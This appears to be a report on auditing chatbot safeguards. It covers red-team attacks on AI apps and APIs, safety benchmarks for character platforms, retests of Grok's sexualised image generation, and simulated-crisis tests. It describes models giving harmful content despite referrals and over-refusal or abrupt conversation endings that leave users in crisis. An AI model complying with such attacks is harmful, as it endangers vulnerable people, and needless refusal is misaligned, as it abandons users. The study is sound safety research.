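The relative measure that vaccine researchers use can show how much protection an app's extra filters and hidden instructions add, with the API as the comparison group. For ChatGPT, the reduction in successful attacks is 1 − 38/62, or about 39%. For Gemini, it is 1 − 67/62, or about −8%, because attacks succeeded slightly more often against the app than against the API.

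Both estimates are imprecise. Even if every attack were independent, the 95% interval for ChatGPT would run from a 9% to a 57% reduction. Gemini's would run from a 17% reduction to a 41% increase, so the app's safeguards might help a little, do nothing or do harm.

A more serious problem with ChatGPT's 38% is that the app and the API ran different models. The researchers attacked GPT-5.3-chat through the API, but the app served their free account a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, 93% of the time and the more capable GPT-5.5 otherwise. The smaller model may be better at refusing. It may also write vaguer answers, which would lower the judge's scores without any safeguard acting.

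To separate these effects, someone would have to attack the app's models through the API. Suppose the app always used GPT-5.3-mini. If 38% of attacks on that model's API succeeded, the app's safeguards would have added nothing. If 62% succeeded, the safeguards would account for the whole 38% reduction. If 77% succeeded, they would have halved the attack success rate. The existing results are consistent with all three cases.

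Steel and colleagues give this warning about ChatGPT but conclude more firmly that Gemini's app adds essentially no protection. The warning applies to Gemini too, because its app served Gemini 3.5 Flash in 60% of cases and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the rest, while the API test used only 3.5 Flash. If the lighter model is easier to attack, the app's safeguards may have compensated for that. This hardly matters to users, because two thirds of the attacks on the app succeeded either way.

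The comparison between app and API is fairest for Claude, because both ran Claude Haiku 4.5. One attack succeeded through the API and four through the app, a difference that could be due to chance. All four successful app attacks were requests for help making intimate images of someone without consent. Claude's app never visibly blocked a conversation, so its resistance probably came mainly from the model's own refusals.

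In all three comparisons, the researchers reached the APIs through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to model providers. Its service may differ from the providers' own, which could have affected the results.

### Blocks and crisis messages

Meta AI's low rate, by contrast, came mostly from its filter, which ended 87% of the conversations (about 52 of 60), often at the harmless opening message, and locked the account for 24 hours. The three successful attacks must have come from the other eight or so conversations, because an attack also ended as soon as it succeeded. Meta AI's 5% therefore mostly measures how its filter treats opening messages and provides little evidence of how the chatbot responds to a harmful request that reaches it.

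Harmless users could be badly affected. The self-harm attacks opened with topics such as coping with pressure at school, and Meta's filter ended 10 of 12 of these conversations. The researchers regard this as the filter working correctly. But if the filter also blocks a worried teenager who asks about exam stress, that is a false activation, and the teenager could lose access for a day. The audit didn't measure how often any of the products block harmless conversations, so Meta AI's 5% and Claude's 7% don't show that the two are equally good.

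Crisis messages also sometimes appeared without protecting the user. In 49 of the 84 self-harm conversations, at least one reply referred the user to a helpline or similar service, but in three of those 49 (6%) the chatbot still produced the harmful material. Chatbots produced it in 37% of the conversations without a referral, so a referral is a sign of a more careful chatbot, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot withheld the material.

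In 86% of the conversations that had a referral, the first came by the fourth turn. A chatbot that hasn't mentioned a helpline after a few messages is therefore unlikely to do so later, even as the conversation gets more dangerous. Claude's app gave a referral in 11 of 12 self-harm conversations, ChatGPT's in six and Gemini's in five.

### One update, opposite effects

Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated all 60 API attacks. The overall result barely changed, from 58% to 62%, but results for individual harms changed a lot. Successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while successful bullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. With so few attacks, some of this may be chance, but it suggests that a company can't assume an update is harmless just because the overall result stays about the same.

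The older model had also performed about equally in both languages. Attacks on the new one succeeded 23 times out of 30 in English and 14 times out of 30 in French. The researchers consider this gap too large to be noise. That seems too confident, because they compared languages on seven systems and repeated attacks on one target tend to have the same result. None of the other systems had a clear language gap, although the researchers had expected filters to work less well in French, based on earlier research.

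Repeating such tests is cheap. The researchers paid about $42 in API fees for the whole audit, not counting the university computer that ran the attacking model. Keeping the tests independent is much harder. The researchers began with fresh accounts but couldn't open a new one for every conversation, and all four apps can remember earlier chats. They found no sign of such memory in the replies, though it could affect a model's answers without being mentioned. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, even if nobody at the company knows about the test.

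The audit also doesn't directly measure whether companies kept their promises, because it took its categories from a bill. All four companies publish a usage policy or a description of their models, but these often don't specify which filters the app runs. Google and Meta have released filters for other developers but haven't disclosed whether their own chatbots use them. Of the four, only Anthropic reports running a named set of filters on its public product and publishes a measurement of how often they refuse ordinary requests.

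### Determined attackers and ordinary users

In its reply to GAO, Anthropic raises the common objection that determined testers don't represent ordinary users. Steel and colleagues make the same point about their own work. Their attacker simulates someone who wants the harmful content and knows something about overcoming refusals. Their results don't show that two thirds of Gemini users who discuss chemistry or school stress will receive something dangerous.

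The objection is weak, though, when applied to tests of misuse safeguards. Companies introduce these safeguards to stop people who want to cause harm, and such people are likely to lie about their purpose and try again after a refusal. A filter that stops only people who state a criminal purpose and then give up doesn't do what most readers would take a promise to prevent misuse to mean.

The testers also weren't especially capable attackers. GAO used common techniques and needed less than half a day. McGill's attacking model is free to download and ran on a single graphics processor, and the researchers switched off a feature that lets the attacker go back and retry after a refusal. Skilled attackers might well have done better. Real attackers have more to fear than testers because a company might report them to the police, which may deter some. These tests can't show what share of real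 attackers would succeed, but they are good evidence that success doesn't require much expertise.

The objection is much stronger for safeguards meant to protect users from harm to themselves, because 20 turns of deliberate manipulation don't resemble a conversation with a teenager in crisis. Tests with simulated distress suit these safeguards better.

### Sixteen AI character platforms

Another approach is to ask dangerous questions without trying to get around refusals. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, presented in February 2026, Wei, Zhang and Tyson did this on 16 services where people chat with invented characters, such as a film hero or a romantic partner. Users create most of the characters, and anyone can talk to them.

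The researchers took 5,000 questions from a public safety benchmark that covers 16 kinds of harm. On each platform, they divided the questions among the 100 most popular characters, 50 each, and then did the same with 100 randomly chosen others. An automated judge rated the answers, and on average 65.1% were unsafe. When the researchers put the same questions to ten general-purpose models, 17.7% of the answers were unsafe. The unsafe share ranged from just under 39% on LoveScape to about 80% on Joyland, and was below 25% for every general-purpose model.

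The gap is so large that the platforms are almost certainly less safe on these questions, but the comparison can't show why. Many platforms run models adapted for role-play, and they add a character's personality and sometimes their own filters. Any of these could cause the difference. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were not new when the study appeared, so 17.7% may be a poor guide to current models.

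The 65.1% figure also does not describe ordinary chats. Wei and colleagues picked the benchmark's "attack-enhanced" questions, which are harder to answer safely than the rest, though they added no manipulation of their own because they wanted the questions to resemble normal use. They also asked each question twice in a row and judged both answers together, partly because some platforms cut long answers short. This gave each character a second chance to produce something unsafe.

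The researchers acknowledge that fiction needs some unpleasant characters. If a platform allows a villain to be cruel, an insult from the villain isn't a failure of any declared safeguard. Adult content allows a better test, because some platforms label which characters may produce it. Characters that shouldn't produce it broke the platforms' own restriction by giving unsafe answers to an average of 46% of the questions in this category.

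A safe answer doesn't prove that a safeguard worked. On JanitorAI, 28% of the safe answers were refusals, and the share was lower on every other platform. In most cases the character answered safely without refusing, perhaps because it misunderstood the question or changed the subject. These answers do no harm, but a company shouldn't assume that its characters will also answer the next question safely.

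Popular characters had higher unsafe rates on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. An average that gives each character equal weight may therefore understate how much unsafe content users see, since they spend more time with the popular ones. The researchers suspect that strict safety measures make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason not to adopt such measures.

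### A retest of Grok's image tool

Covert tests can also check whether a company has fixed a known failure. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make images that undressed real women and children. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on January 9 that xAI, as Grok's developer was then called, had limited image tools on the social network X to paying users. The separate Grok app still let anyone generate images for free. On X, this first restriction required a subscription, which does not show that the person in a photo has consented.

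On January 14, X announced further technical measures. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank then found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the Grok content it analysed from mid-January. This is weak evidence about whether the measures worked, because Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult content, so the analysis could include many images that xAI permitted.

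Reuters tested the prohibited behaviour more directly. Its article *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after X had announced the new measures. They told the chatbot explicitly that the people in the pictures did not consent. In some prompts, they added that the person was vulnerable or that the pictures would be humiliating, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

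*New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts in one round (82%) and 29 of 43 in a later one (67%). The fall may reflect a real improvement, but a difference of this size could also be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so it was possible to build a safeguard that recognised them.

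Whether X broke its promise depends on which images the promise covered. The new measures applied to Grok's public output, and the reporters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many sexualised images, though the chatbot still made them in private conversations. If the declared safeguard covers only public posts, those private images aren't qualifying episodes, and the fix achieved at least part of its aim. But a safeguard that narrow would give the people in the pictures little protection, since a user can save an image from a private chat and post it anywhere. The public fix also seems to have been incomplete. Particle.news also cites the news site MediaNama, which found that Grok's X account was still undressing women in photos for some paying users.

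The retest shows that the problem persisted, but not how much the measures reduced it, because both rounds took place after the announcement. To calculate a relative reduction, the reporters would have needed to send the same prompts to both the public account and the private chatbot before January 14.

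## Simulated users in crisis

To test crisis safeguards, researchers simulate a person who reveals, openly or indirectly, that they are in danger and who doesn't try to get around refusals. Researchers can vary the danger and repeat the conversation on many products, which would be unethical with suicidal volunteers.

### Scripts and scoring

The simplest method is a fixed script. Heston (2023), in *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression*, sent chatbots four messages, starting with "I am depressed" and ending with one implying that the user had the means to end their life. He sent each message regardless of the chatbot's last reply. In a second script, the simulated user went through the nine items of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and reported every symptom "nearly every day".

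Heston recorded the message at which the chatbot first recommended a human counsellor, the message at which it ended the conversation, and whether it gave a suicide hotline at that point. He then kept sending messages and went back to the start of the script to see whether the chatbot would resume.

In these simulations, testers measure time in messages instead of minutes. They can set the harm deadline at a particular message, such as the one in which the user is about to act, and count any help after it as late.

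A fixed script makes chatbots easy to compare, but the scripted user ignores the chatbot's replies. Many newer tests therefore have a language model play the user and respond to each reply. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), developed mainly at the mental health company Spring Health, simulates conversations about suicidal thoughts in this way and scores the chatbot against a clinical rubric. But no two chatbots get quite the same conversation, and the simulated user may not behave like a real one.

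Researchers have tried to check whether simulated users resemble real people. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) had two raters with doctoral training in clinical psychology judge how much distress a sample of simulated messages expressed, then compared their ratings with the intended level. The raters saw each message on its own, so they could confirm that it sounded distressed but not that the conversation developed as a real one would. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and rated those made with the new method as more authentic than those made with older ones. That comparison doesn't establish how closely the new patients resemble real people.

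### Chatbots that stop and start again

In September 2023, Heston tested 25 counselling chatbots that people had built on ChatGPT-3.5 and shared on the website FlowGPT. On average, they first recommended talking to a human after about the second message in the four-message script and the fourth in the nine-message script. They ended the conversation only near the end of each script. Heston concluded that the chatbots were dangerously slow to react.

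The averages make the referrals look later than they usually were. The median chatbot referred the user to a human after the first message of the short script and the second message of the long one. The conversations also ended late partly because only the last message in each of Heston's scripts mentions suicidal thoughts or a means of suicide. Ending the conversation earlier, such as when the user reports trouble sleeping, would hardly make a chatbot safer.

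A more worrying result is that 22 of the 25 chatbots resumed the conversation when the script returned to milder messages, although all but one had ended it at some point. Someone who mentions a means of suicide and then says only "I am depressed" is still at risk. The safeguard apparently reacted to the latest message instead of the whole conversation.

The chatbots' final messages were so similar that Heston suspected a common safeguard inside ChatGPT. If he is right, his 25 tests were more like repeated tests of one safeguard, and the 88% resumption rate describes ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023, not chatbots in general. Resuming the dialogue isn't always wrong, since a chatbot that asks whether the user is safe and repeats the offer of help may do more good than one that stays silent. Heston recorded only whether the dialogue restarted, and he left open whether continuing it raises or lowers the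 risk of self-harm.

### Helplines and wrong numbers

Only two of Heston's 25 chatbots gave a suicide hotline when they ended the conversation. Two years later, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) tested 29 apps that advertise mental health support. The test messages escalated along the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a common clinical tool. The researchers checked whether each app responded consistently and responsibly, gave the correct emergency number, advised contacting a specialist and clearly stated its limits.

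Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* and report that no app met the full criteria, 15 (51.72%) met only a relaxed standard, and 14 (48.28%) were inadequate. Some of the 15 might still have led a user to help, so the lack of any full pass reflects the strictness of the criteria as much as the quality of the apps.

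The wrong phone numbers are harder to excuse. Most apps gave numbers for the United States, and even after the testers entered their location, only slightly more than half gave the right one. An app that gives a user in Poland an American number has detected the danger and responded, but the number can't help the user, and a test that counts any phone number as a referral would still record a success.

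This may be why reviewers describe the study differently. Elbarbary and colleagues list missing emergency contacts among the most common failures. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) write in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that most of the chatbots provided emergency resources but often got the details wrong. Both descriptions can be true if a useless number counts as missing in one review and inaccurate in the other.

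Testers also need to record whether the chatbot offers a crisis hotline number without being asked, because someone in a crisis may never ask. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, many therapy chatbots gave the national suicide hotline number after the user reported passive suicidal thoughts, but often only once the testers had asked how to reach a person.

### Written policies and actual replies

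In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (October 2025), Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues compared what companies write with what their chatbots do. They examined 25 popular products: 15 companion chatbots, which offer something like a friend or partner, and 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager in three emergencies with each chatbot (suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use), for a total of 75 conversations. Two paediatricians then rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

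| | Companion chatbots | General assistants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company had a written self-harm policy | 7 of 15 (47%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| Reply was clinically appropriate | 10 of 45 (22%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 35 of 75 (47%) |
| Reply recognised the need for more urgent care | 18 of 45 (40%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Reply referred the user to a specific resource | 5 of 45 (11%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 27 of 75 (36%) |

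Subtracting 47% from 68% doesn't show how often companies broke their promises, because the 68% counts chatbots with a policy, while the 47% counts conversations, two thirds of which weren't about suicide. A self-harm policy may also forbid certain content without committing the company to have its chatbot refer anyone to help. To measure whether companies kept their promises, researchers would have to read the policies of the 17 chatbots that have one and score each chatbot only on the conversations its policy covers.

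The general assistants' better replies don't show that written policies work, either, because their companies differ from the companion chatbots' companies in other ways, including size. The median general assistant had about 152 million visits a month, while the median companion had 1.8 million. Comparing the seven companion chatbots that had a policy with the eight that didn't would be more informative.

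The last two rows help show where the chatbots failed. If every referral came in a conversation where the chatbot had recognised the need for care, the general assistants made a referral in 81% of the conversations where they recognised that need, and the companions in 28%. Better detection alone would therefore do little for the companions' users. Age limits would also do little. Nine of the 15 companion services set a minimum age of 18, but only five of the 15 checked age at all, even when entering a date of birth counted as a check.

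### The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people how urgently to seek medical care, on January 7, 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports tests that began two days later. The tests covered the product's medical advice and a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the US.

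The team wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, ranging from a wish not to wake up at one end to thoughts of a specific method at the other. Each scenario came in two versions, one with only the patient's account and one that added findings such as normal blood tests. They sent each of the 14 versions 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex.

The banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions. The other ten accounted for 160 of the 224 responses, so it appeared in at most 29% of them overall. The clearest failure involved a 27-year-old who had thought about a particular method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when no blood test results were included but never when normal results were, although blood tests have no bearing on whether someone is suicidal.

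The researchers also found that the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did, a pattern they call "paradoxically inverted". The evidence for an inversion is weaker than the evidence that the banner is inconsistent. One of the six versions in which the patient had identified a method triggered the banner, compared with three of the other eight. If chance decided which four of the 14 versions got a banner, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 40% of the time. The 16 repetitions add little evidence, because repeats of one version tended to give the same result. The test does establish that the banner did not become more reliable as the described risk rose.

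In all 32 responses for the 27-year-old, including those without the banner, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The physicians on the team considered this advice acceptable, but without the banner the user didn't get the quickest route to a crisis counsellor. The researchers asked for every answer in a fixed format with one of four urgency levels, and they didn't test whether a more natural message would have affected whether the banner appeared.

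### A fair average with the wrong cases

A single rate gives every episode equal weight, so a safeguard that works best in mild cases can still score reasonably well. For example, a banner scores 62% if it appears in 60 of 80 mild episodes but in only 2 of the 20 most dangerous ones, in which the user has a plan.

Lowering the detector's threshold, the usual remedy for missed cases, may not help. If the detector gives severe cases lower scores than mild ones, a lower threshold will flag more mild cases, and probably some harmless conversations, before it reaches the severe ones. The company would have to retrain the detector instead. Users who have seen the banner on bad days may also draw the wrong conclusion when it doesn't appear on their worst day.

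ChatGPT Health's medical advice shows the same problem with averages. It chose the right level of urgency in about 66% of responses to cases with one correct answer. The rate was 93% for cases that needed a doctor within weeks but 48% for emergencies. Even the emergency rate depends on the choice of cases, because all 64 responses concerned either an asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, none of its 128 responses underestimated the urgency. Including them would cut the share of underestimated emergencies from 52% to 17%. A published rate for severe cases should therefore come with a list of the cases tested.

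### Subtle signs and mixed replies

Chatbots have improved since Heston's test, most of all where the danger is easiest to see. A study cited by Elbarbary and colleagues examined seven chatbots in spring 2023 and again in summer 2024, and found that their answers about suicide had become more accurate and put more emphasis on the 988 line.

In a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, also covered in the review, three chatbots each answered 30 questions about suicide 100 times, for 9,000 responses in total. Clinicians had sorted the questions by risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. For questions between these extremes, the likelihood of a direct answer hardly followed the clinicians' ratings. The study used only 30 different questions, so it is less precise than 9,000 responses might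 suggest, and it tested single questions rather than conversations.

Tests with longer conversations had similar results. The company Mpathic evaluated six leading models in clinician-led scenarios. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had trouble when risk was subtle or built up slowly. A Common Sense Media report quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* found appropriate replies in brief exchanges but much worse ones in long conversations like those teenagers have.

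The length of a simulation limits what it can find. SIM-VAIL, an automated audit published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested nine chatbots with 30 user profiles in 810 conversations. It found that chatbots can reinforce harmful thought patterns. The conversations lasted at most ten turns, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health. That is too short to show how a chatbot behaves after weeks of daily use.

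In the largest recent test, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but that most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

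Transluce also found that help and harm increasingly occur in the same reply. A chatbot may urge the user to seek support and then supply the note anyway. In some of the McGill conversations, too, a helpline referral didn't stop the harmful material. A test that only checks for a helpline number would pass such a reply, so tests need separate scores for offering help and for withholding what could do harm.

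### Harm from ending a conversation

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models with a script of 30 messages, representing 30 days, in which a stressed and isolated man slid towards psychosis. After the last message, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering. A test of refusals might count that as the safest response, but it could leave a real person alone at the worst point of a crisis.

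Ni and Yang (2025) call this danger "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm". They argue that when a safeguard cuts off someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support, the interruption can increase distress and the risk of harm. They do not measure this effect, but some users have described it. *ChatGPT as therapy* (Collins and colleagues, 2025) studied Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for mental health. According to the summary of that study in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Shankar, Lim and Xu, 2026), safeguards harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

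Reddit posts can't show how common this is, because people who felt abandoned may be more likely to post than people the same safeguard helped. Of the 27 studies Shankar and colleagues reviewed, four reported misfiring safeguards and 21 reported inadequate crisis detection. These are counts of studies rather than users, and researchers have mostly looked for missed crises. A scripted user can't report feeling abandoned, so the tests described above would rarely detect this harm.

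Experts disagree about what a chatbot should do instead. Pichowicz wants it to tell users directly that it can't help and that they should call a professional immediately. He has good reason, since an app that imitates a crisis counsellor may give people a false sense of security. But his advice depends on users making the call. Zuromski and colleagues, who work at the support service Crisis Text Line, cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line that the chatbot had recommended, and some found the recommendation distressing.

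Blanket refusals would also cut off people who are not in immediate danger. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which chatbots refused to answer questions as harmless as "What is suicide?" Ateev Mehrotra, a co-author of the study with 9,000 responses, said in a news report carried by The Standard that cautious lawyers might want chatbots to refuse any question containing the word "suicide", but "that's not what we want". In a survey of 1,006 student users of the companion app Replika, cited by Elbarbary and colleagues, 3% (about 30 people) said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Self-reports can't prove that it did, but they are a reason to be cautious about cutting such users off.

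A chatbot can withhold dangerous information without ending the conversation, which is probably the better default until a person takes over. Zuromski and colleagues suggest studying a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user to a human counsellor in real time. They acknowledge unsolved problems, such as who is liable and what happens when no counsellor is free.

The protection efficiency rate can also fail to show the harm of ending a crisis conversation abruptly. If a company declares that its chatbot ends conversations about suicide, every abrupt ending counts as a success. The false activation rate doesn't capture this harm either, because it covers only harmless episodes and these users are in danger. Testers should therefore report separately how often a chatbot ends a crisis conversation without giving the user a working contact or a way to continue.

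### Simulated and real users

A simulated user's reaction is weak evidence of how a person would react. In the experiments for *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), language models played both sides of every conversation. The researchers told some assistants to flatter distressed users and not to direct them to human support. In the conversations the team read, the assistants usually still pointed suicidal users to a crisis line or to people they knew. The flattery had little effect on the simulated users, but the paper states that this is not evidence that such an assistant is safe for people.

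Scripts also depend on the researchers' guesses about what people write. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots, and nearly all the research was in English. These guesses can change the result considerably. A chatbot that recognises 95% of explicit statements and 40% of indirect ones would score 84% on a script that is four-fifths explicit, but it would detect only 51% of what real users write if four-fifths of that is indirect.

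Transluce tried to narrow this gap with anonymised patterns from OpenAI and Anthropic, which scanned users' chats but did not share the conversations themselves. These patterns should make the simulated users more realistic, but outside testers must then rely on the companies they are testing to describe real use accurately.

Even a realistic script ends with the chatbot's reply, so it can't show whether a person would read the banner, call the number or survive. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that had followed young users over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk or their search for help. They propose asking adolescents at high risk to answer short surveys several times a day and share their chat transcripts, so that researchers can link what a chatbot said to what the person did next. Companies could answer part of this question sooner because they already have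 data on how many users follow a link to a crisis service.

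## Timed field tests of alerts, removals and warnings

A crisis banner appears with the chatbot's reply, but an email to a parent or the removal of a picture may come hours or weeks after the danger begins. Testers measure this delay by staging a dangerous situation on the live product and recording when each step happens. The measured delay depends heavily on which two steps they compare.

### Where the clock starts and stops

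Suppose someone posts a fake nude picture of a woman at 9:00 on Monday. She finds it on Thursday and reports it at 10:00. The platform asks for more information, and she sends a complete request at 10:00 on Friday. The picture comes down at 8:00 on Sunday.

| Clock starts when | Time until removal |
|---|---|
| The picture goes up | 143 hours |
| She first reports it | 70 hours |
| She sends a complete request | 46 hours |

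Under a 48-hour limit, the platform was on time by the last clock and much too late by the other two. When the clock stops matters as much as when it starts. If an employee read her first report within 20 minutes, the platform could advertise a 20-minute review time, even though the picture stayed up for almost three more days.

When the clock starts should depend on what the provider promises. If a company says its software detects danger by itself, the clock should start when the danger appears, because slow detection is part of the delay. If the company promises only to act on reports, the clock should start when it receives the report, and testers should state separately how long the harm had gone on before then.

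The clock should stop when the protection takes effect. A removal takes effect when nobody can see any copy that the promise covers. For an alert, testers can record when the message arrives but not when a real parent would read it, and an email that arrives at two in the morning may go unread for five hours. A company's own figure, measured from when it flags the problem to when it sends the email, will usually be shorter than the delay the family experiences.

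### Alerts from ChatGPT to parents

When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that parents could expect alerts hours after a concerning conversation. In the first tests, that November, delays were longer. According to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media sent messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm, and alerts either took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive or never came.

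Two companies that sell monitoring software to parents got opposite results with ChatGPT's alerts. Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* on BrightCanary's website, reports that repeated explicit messages triggered no alert. Carter, in *ChatGPT Parental Controls* on AirDroid's website, reports that alerts arrived within two minutes.

| Tester | Date | Delay before the alert arrived |
|---|---|---|
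| Common Sense Media | November 2025 | 24 to more than 48 hours; sometimes no alert |
| Nelson | Published January 2026 | No alert |
| Carter | June 2026 | Up to two minutes |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | From July 2026 | Three hours and three days on one account; no alert on more than a dozen new accounts |

These tests don't show that later versions were reliably faster. The two-minute alerts are by far the quickest, but Carter doesn't give the number of conversations, their wording, or how long the accounts had been linked. Commercial bias probably doesn't explain the speed, since AirDroid gains nothing by making ChatGPT's free alerts look good, though BrightCanary does gain from a test in which those alerts fail. Two minutes also leaves little time for the human review OpenAI has described, so either the reviewers were very quick or these alerts skipped review.

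Common Sense Media's two rounds make the best comparison because the Youth AI Safety Institute is part of that organisation. The quickest alert reported in 2026 took three hours, compared with 24 hours in 2025, but another took three days. With so few alerts, the difference could come from the accounts or the messages rather than from any change at OpenAI.

A third safety group, the Family Online Safety Institute, ran tests with a simulated teenager. Its *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* lists "delayed enforcement" among its concerns, which might mean late alerts or settings that were slow to take effect. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* dates the evaluation to November 2025 and notes that it can't establish how the current product performs.

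OpenAI's one-hour target is also hard to check from outside, because only OpenAI knows when its software flagged a conversation. The Youth AI Safety Institute counted from the first mention of a crisis. If OpenAI counts from the flag instead, an alert sent three hours after the first mention could have met the target, since the flag may have come two hours after that mention.

OpenAI's promise to alert parents has become weaker, though it now covers more dangers. In its original announcement, OpenAI said "we will contact parents" if reviewers saw signs of acute distress. On its help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, it now says that ChatGPT "may send" a notification "in limited situations", so a missing alert would no longer break the promise. In July 2026, OpenAI added alerts for when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity, according to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*,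 the Swedish version of the announcement. ChatGPT for Teens added alerts for disordered eating in August.

Engadget asked OpenAI which conversations about eating disorders would lead to an alert, and OpenAI said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could. This trigger is too vague for testers to know which message to start timing from. In August, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how long alerts take and how often they fail to arrive.

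### Two ways to report the same picture

Removals are easier to time than alerts because anyone can check whether a picture is still online. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested removals on the social network X by posting AI-generated nude pictures of women who don't exist. They posted each of five pictures from ten new accounts, making 50 posts.

The researchers reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement under a US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and the posts from the other five under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. In both cases, they posed as the woman in the picture and asked X to remove it immediately.

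| Route | Pictures removed within 21 days | Time from report to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 25 of 25 | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average |
| Non-consensual nudity | 0 of 25 | More than 21 days |

X also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group. It took no action against the other five, although its nudity policy called for immediate and permanent suspension of the original poster of such a picture.

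The 50 reports were not independent, because each account had five posts and the researchers filed the reports for each route within two days. But the result is convincing even if each account counts only once. If the route made no difference and X acted on five of the ten accounts for other reasons, the chance that those five would be exactly the copyright group is 1 in 252. The copyright reports were longer and were filed a week later, but neither difference is likely to explain such a complete split.

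X might have treated a widely shared picture differently. The test pictures had about eight views each after three weeks, and a platform may give priority to posts that are spreading. The researchers kept the audience small to avoid exposing other users to the pictures.

They also waited 10 to 19 days before reporting anything, which gave X a chance to find the pictures itself, but X removed none in that time. This isn't necessarily a failure, because X allows consensual adult content and a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. It is therefore fair to time this safeguard from the report, even though most of the harm may already have happened by then. The researchers cite earlier work in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours.

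The quick route, a copyright complaint, has serious drawbacks for victims. The person filing must give a full name and street address, which X passes on to whoever posted the picture. Only the copyright holder, usually the photographer, can file, so a woman whose face appears in somebody else's deepfake may have no valid claim. In preliminary tests, X removed only the post named in the report and left up an identical one on the same account.

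### The 48-hour duty in the United States

The audit describes X before federal law covered these pictures. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, applies to real and AI-generated images and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. According to *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a platform must remove an intimate picture or video, and any identical copies it knows about, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC has enforced this duty since May 19, 2026, and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

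X would have met this limit for every copyright removal in the audit but for none of the reports under its nudity policy. If each picture counted as one violation, the 25 failures could now cost a company about $1.3 million. The rule on identical copies also covers the duplicates that X left online.

The 48-hour period starts only with a "valid" request, however. In the preliminary tests on X, the company responded to a brief copyright message by asking for more information instead of removing the picture. If a platform did the same under the Act, it might argue that the period began only when the victim sent the missing details. A timed test should therefore record the times of both the first request and the valid one.

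Early compliance checks looked at whether platforms had a removal process, not how fast it worked. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report deepfake nudes on all but one, Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky appeared to require an account, which a victim may not have. The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools remove clothing from photos, because they appeared to offer victims no removal process.

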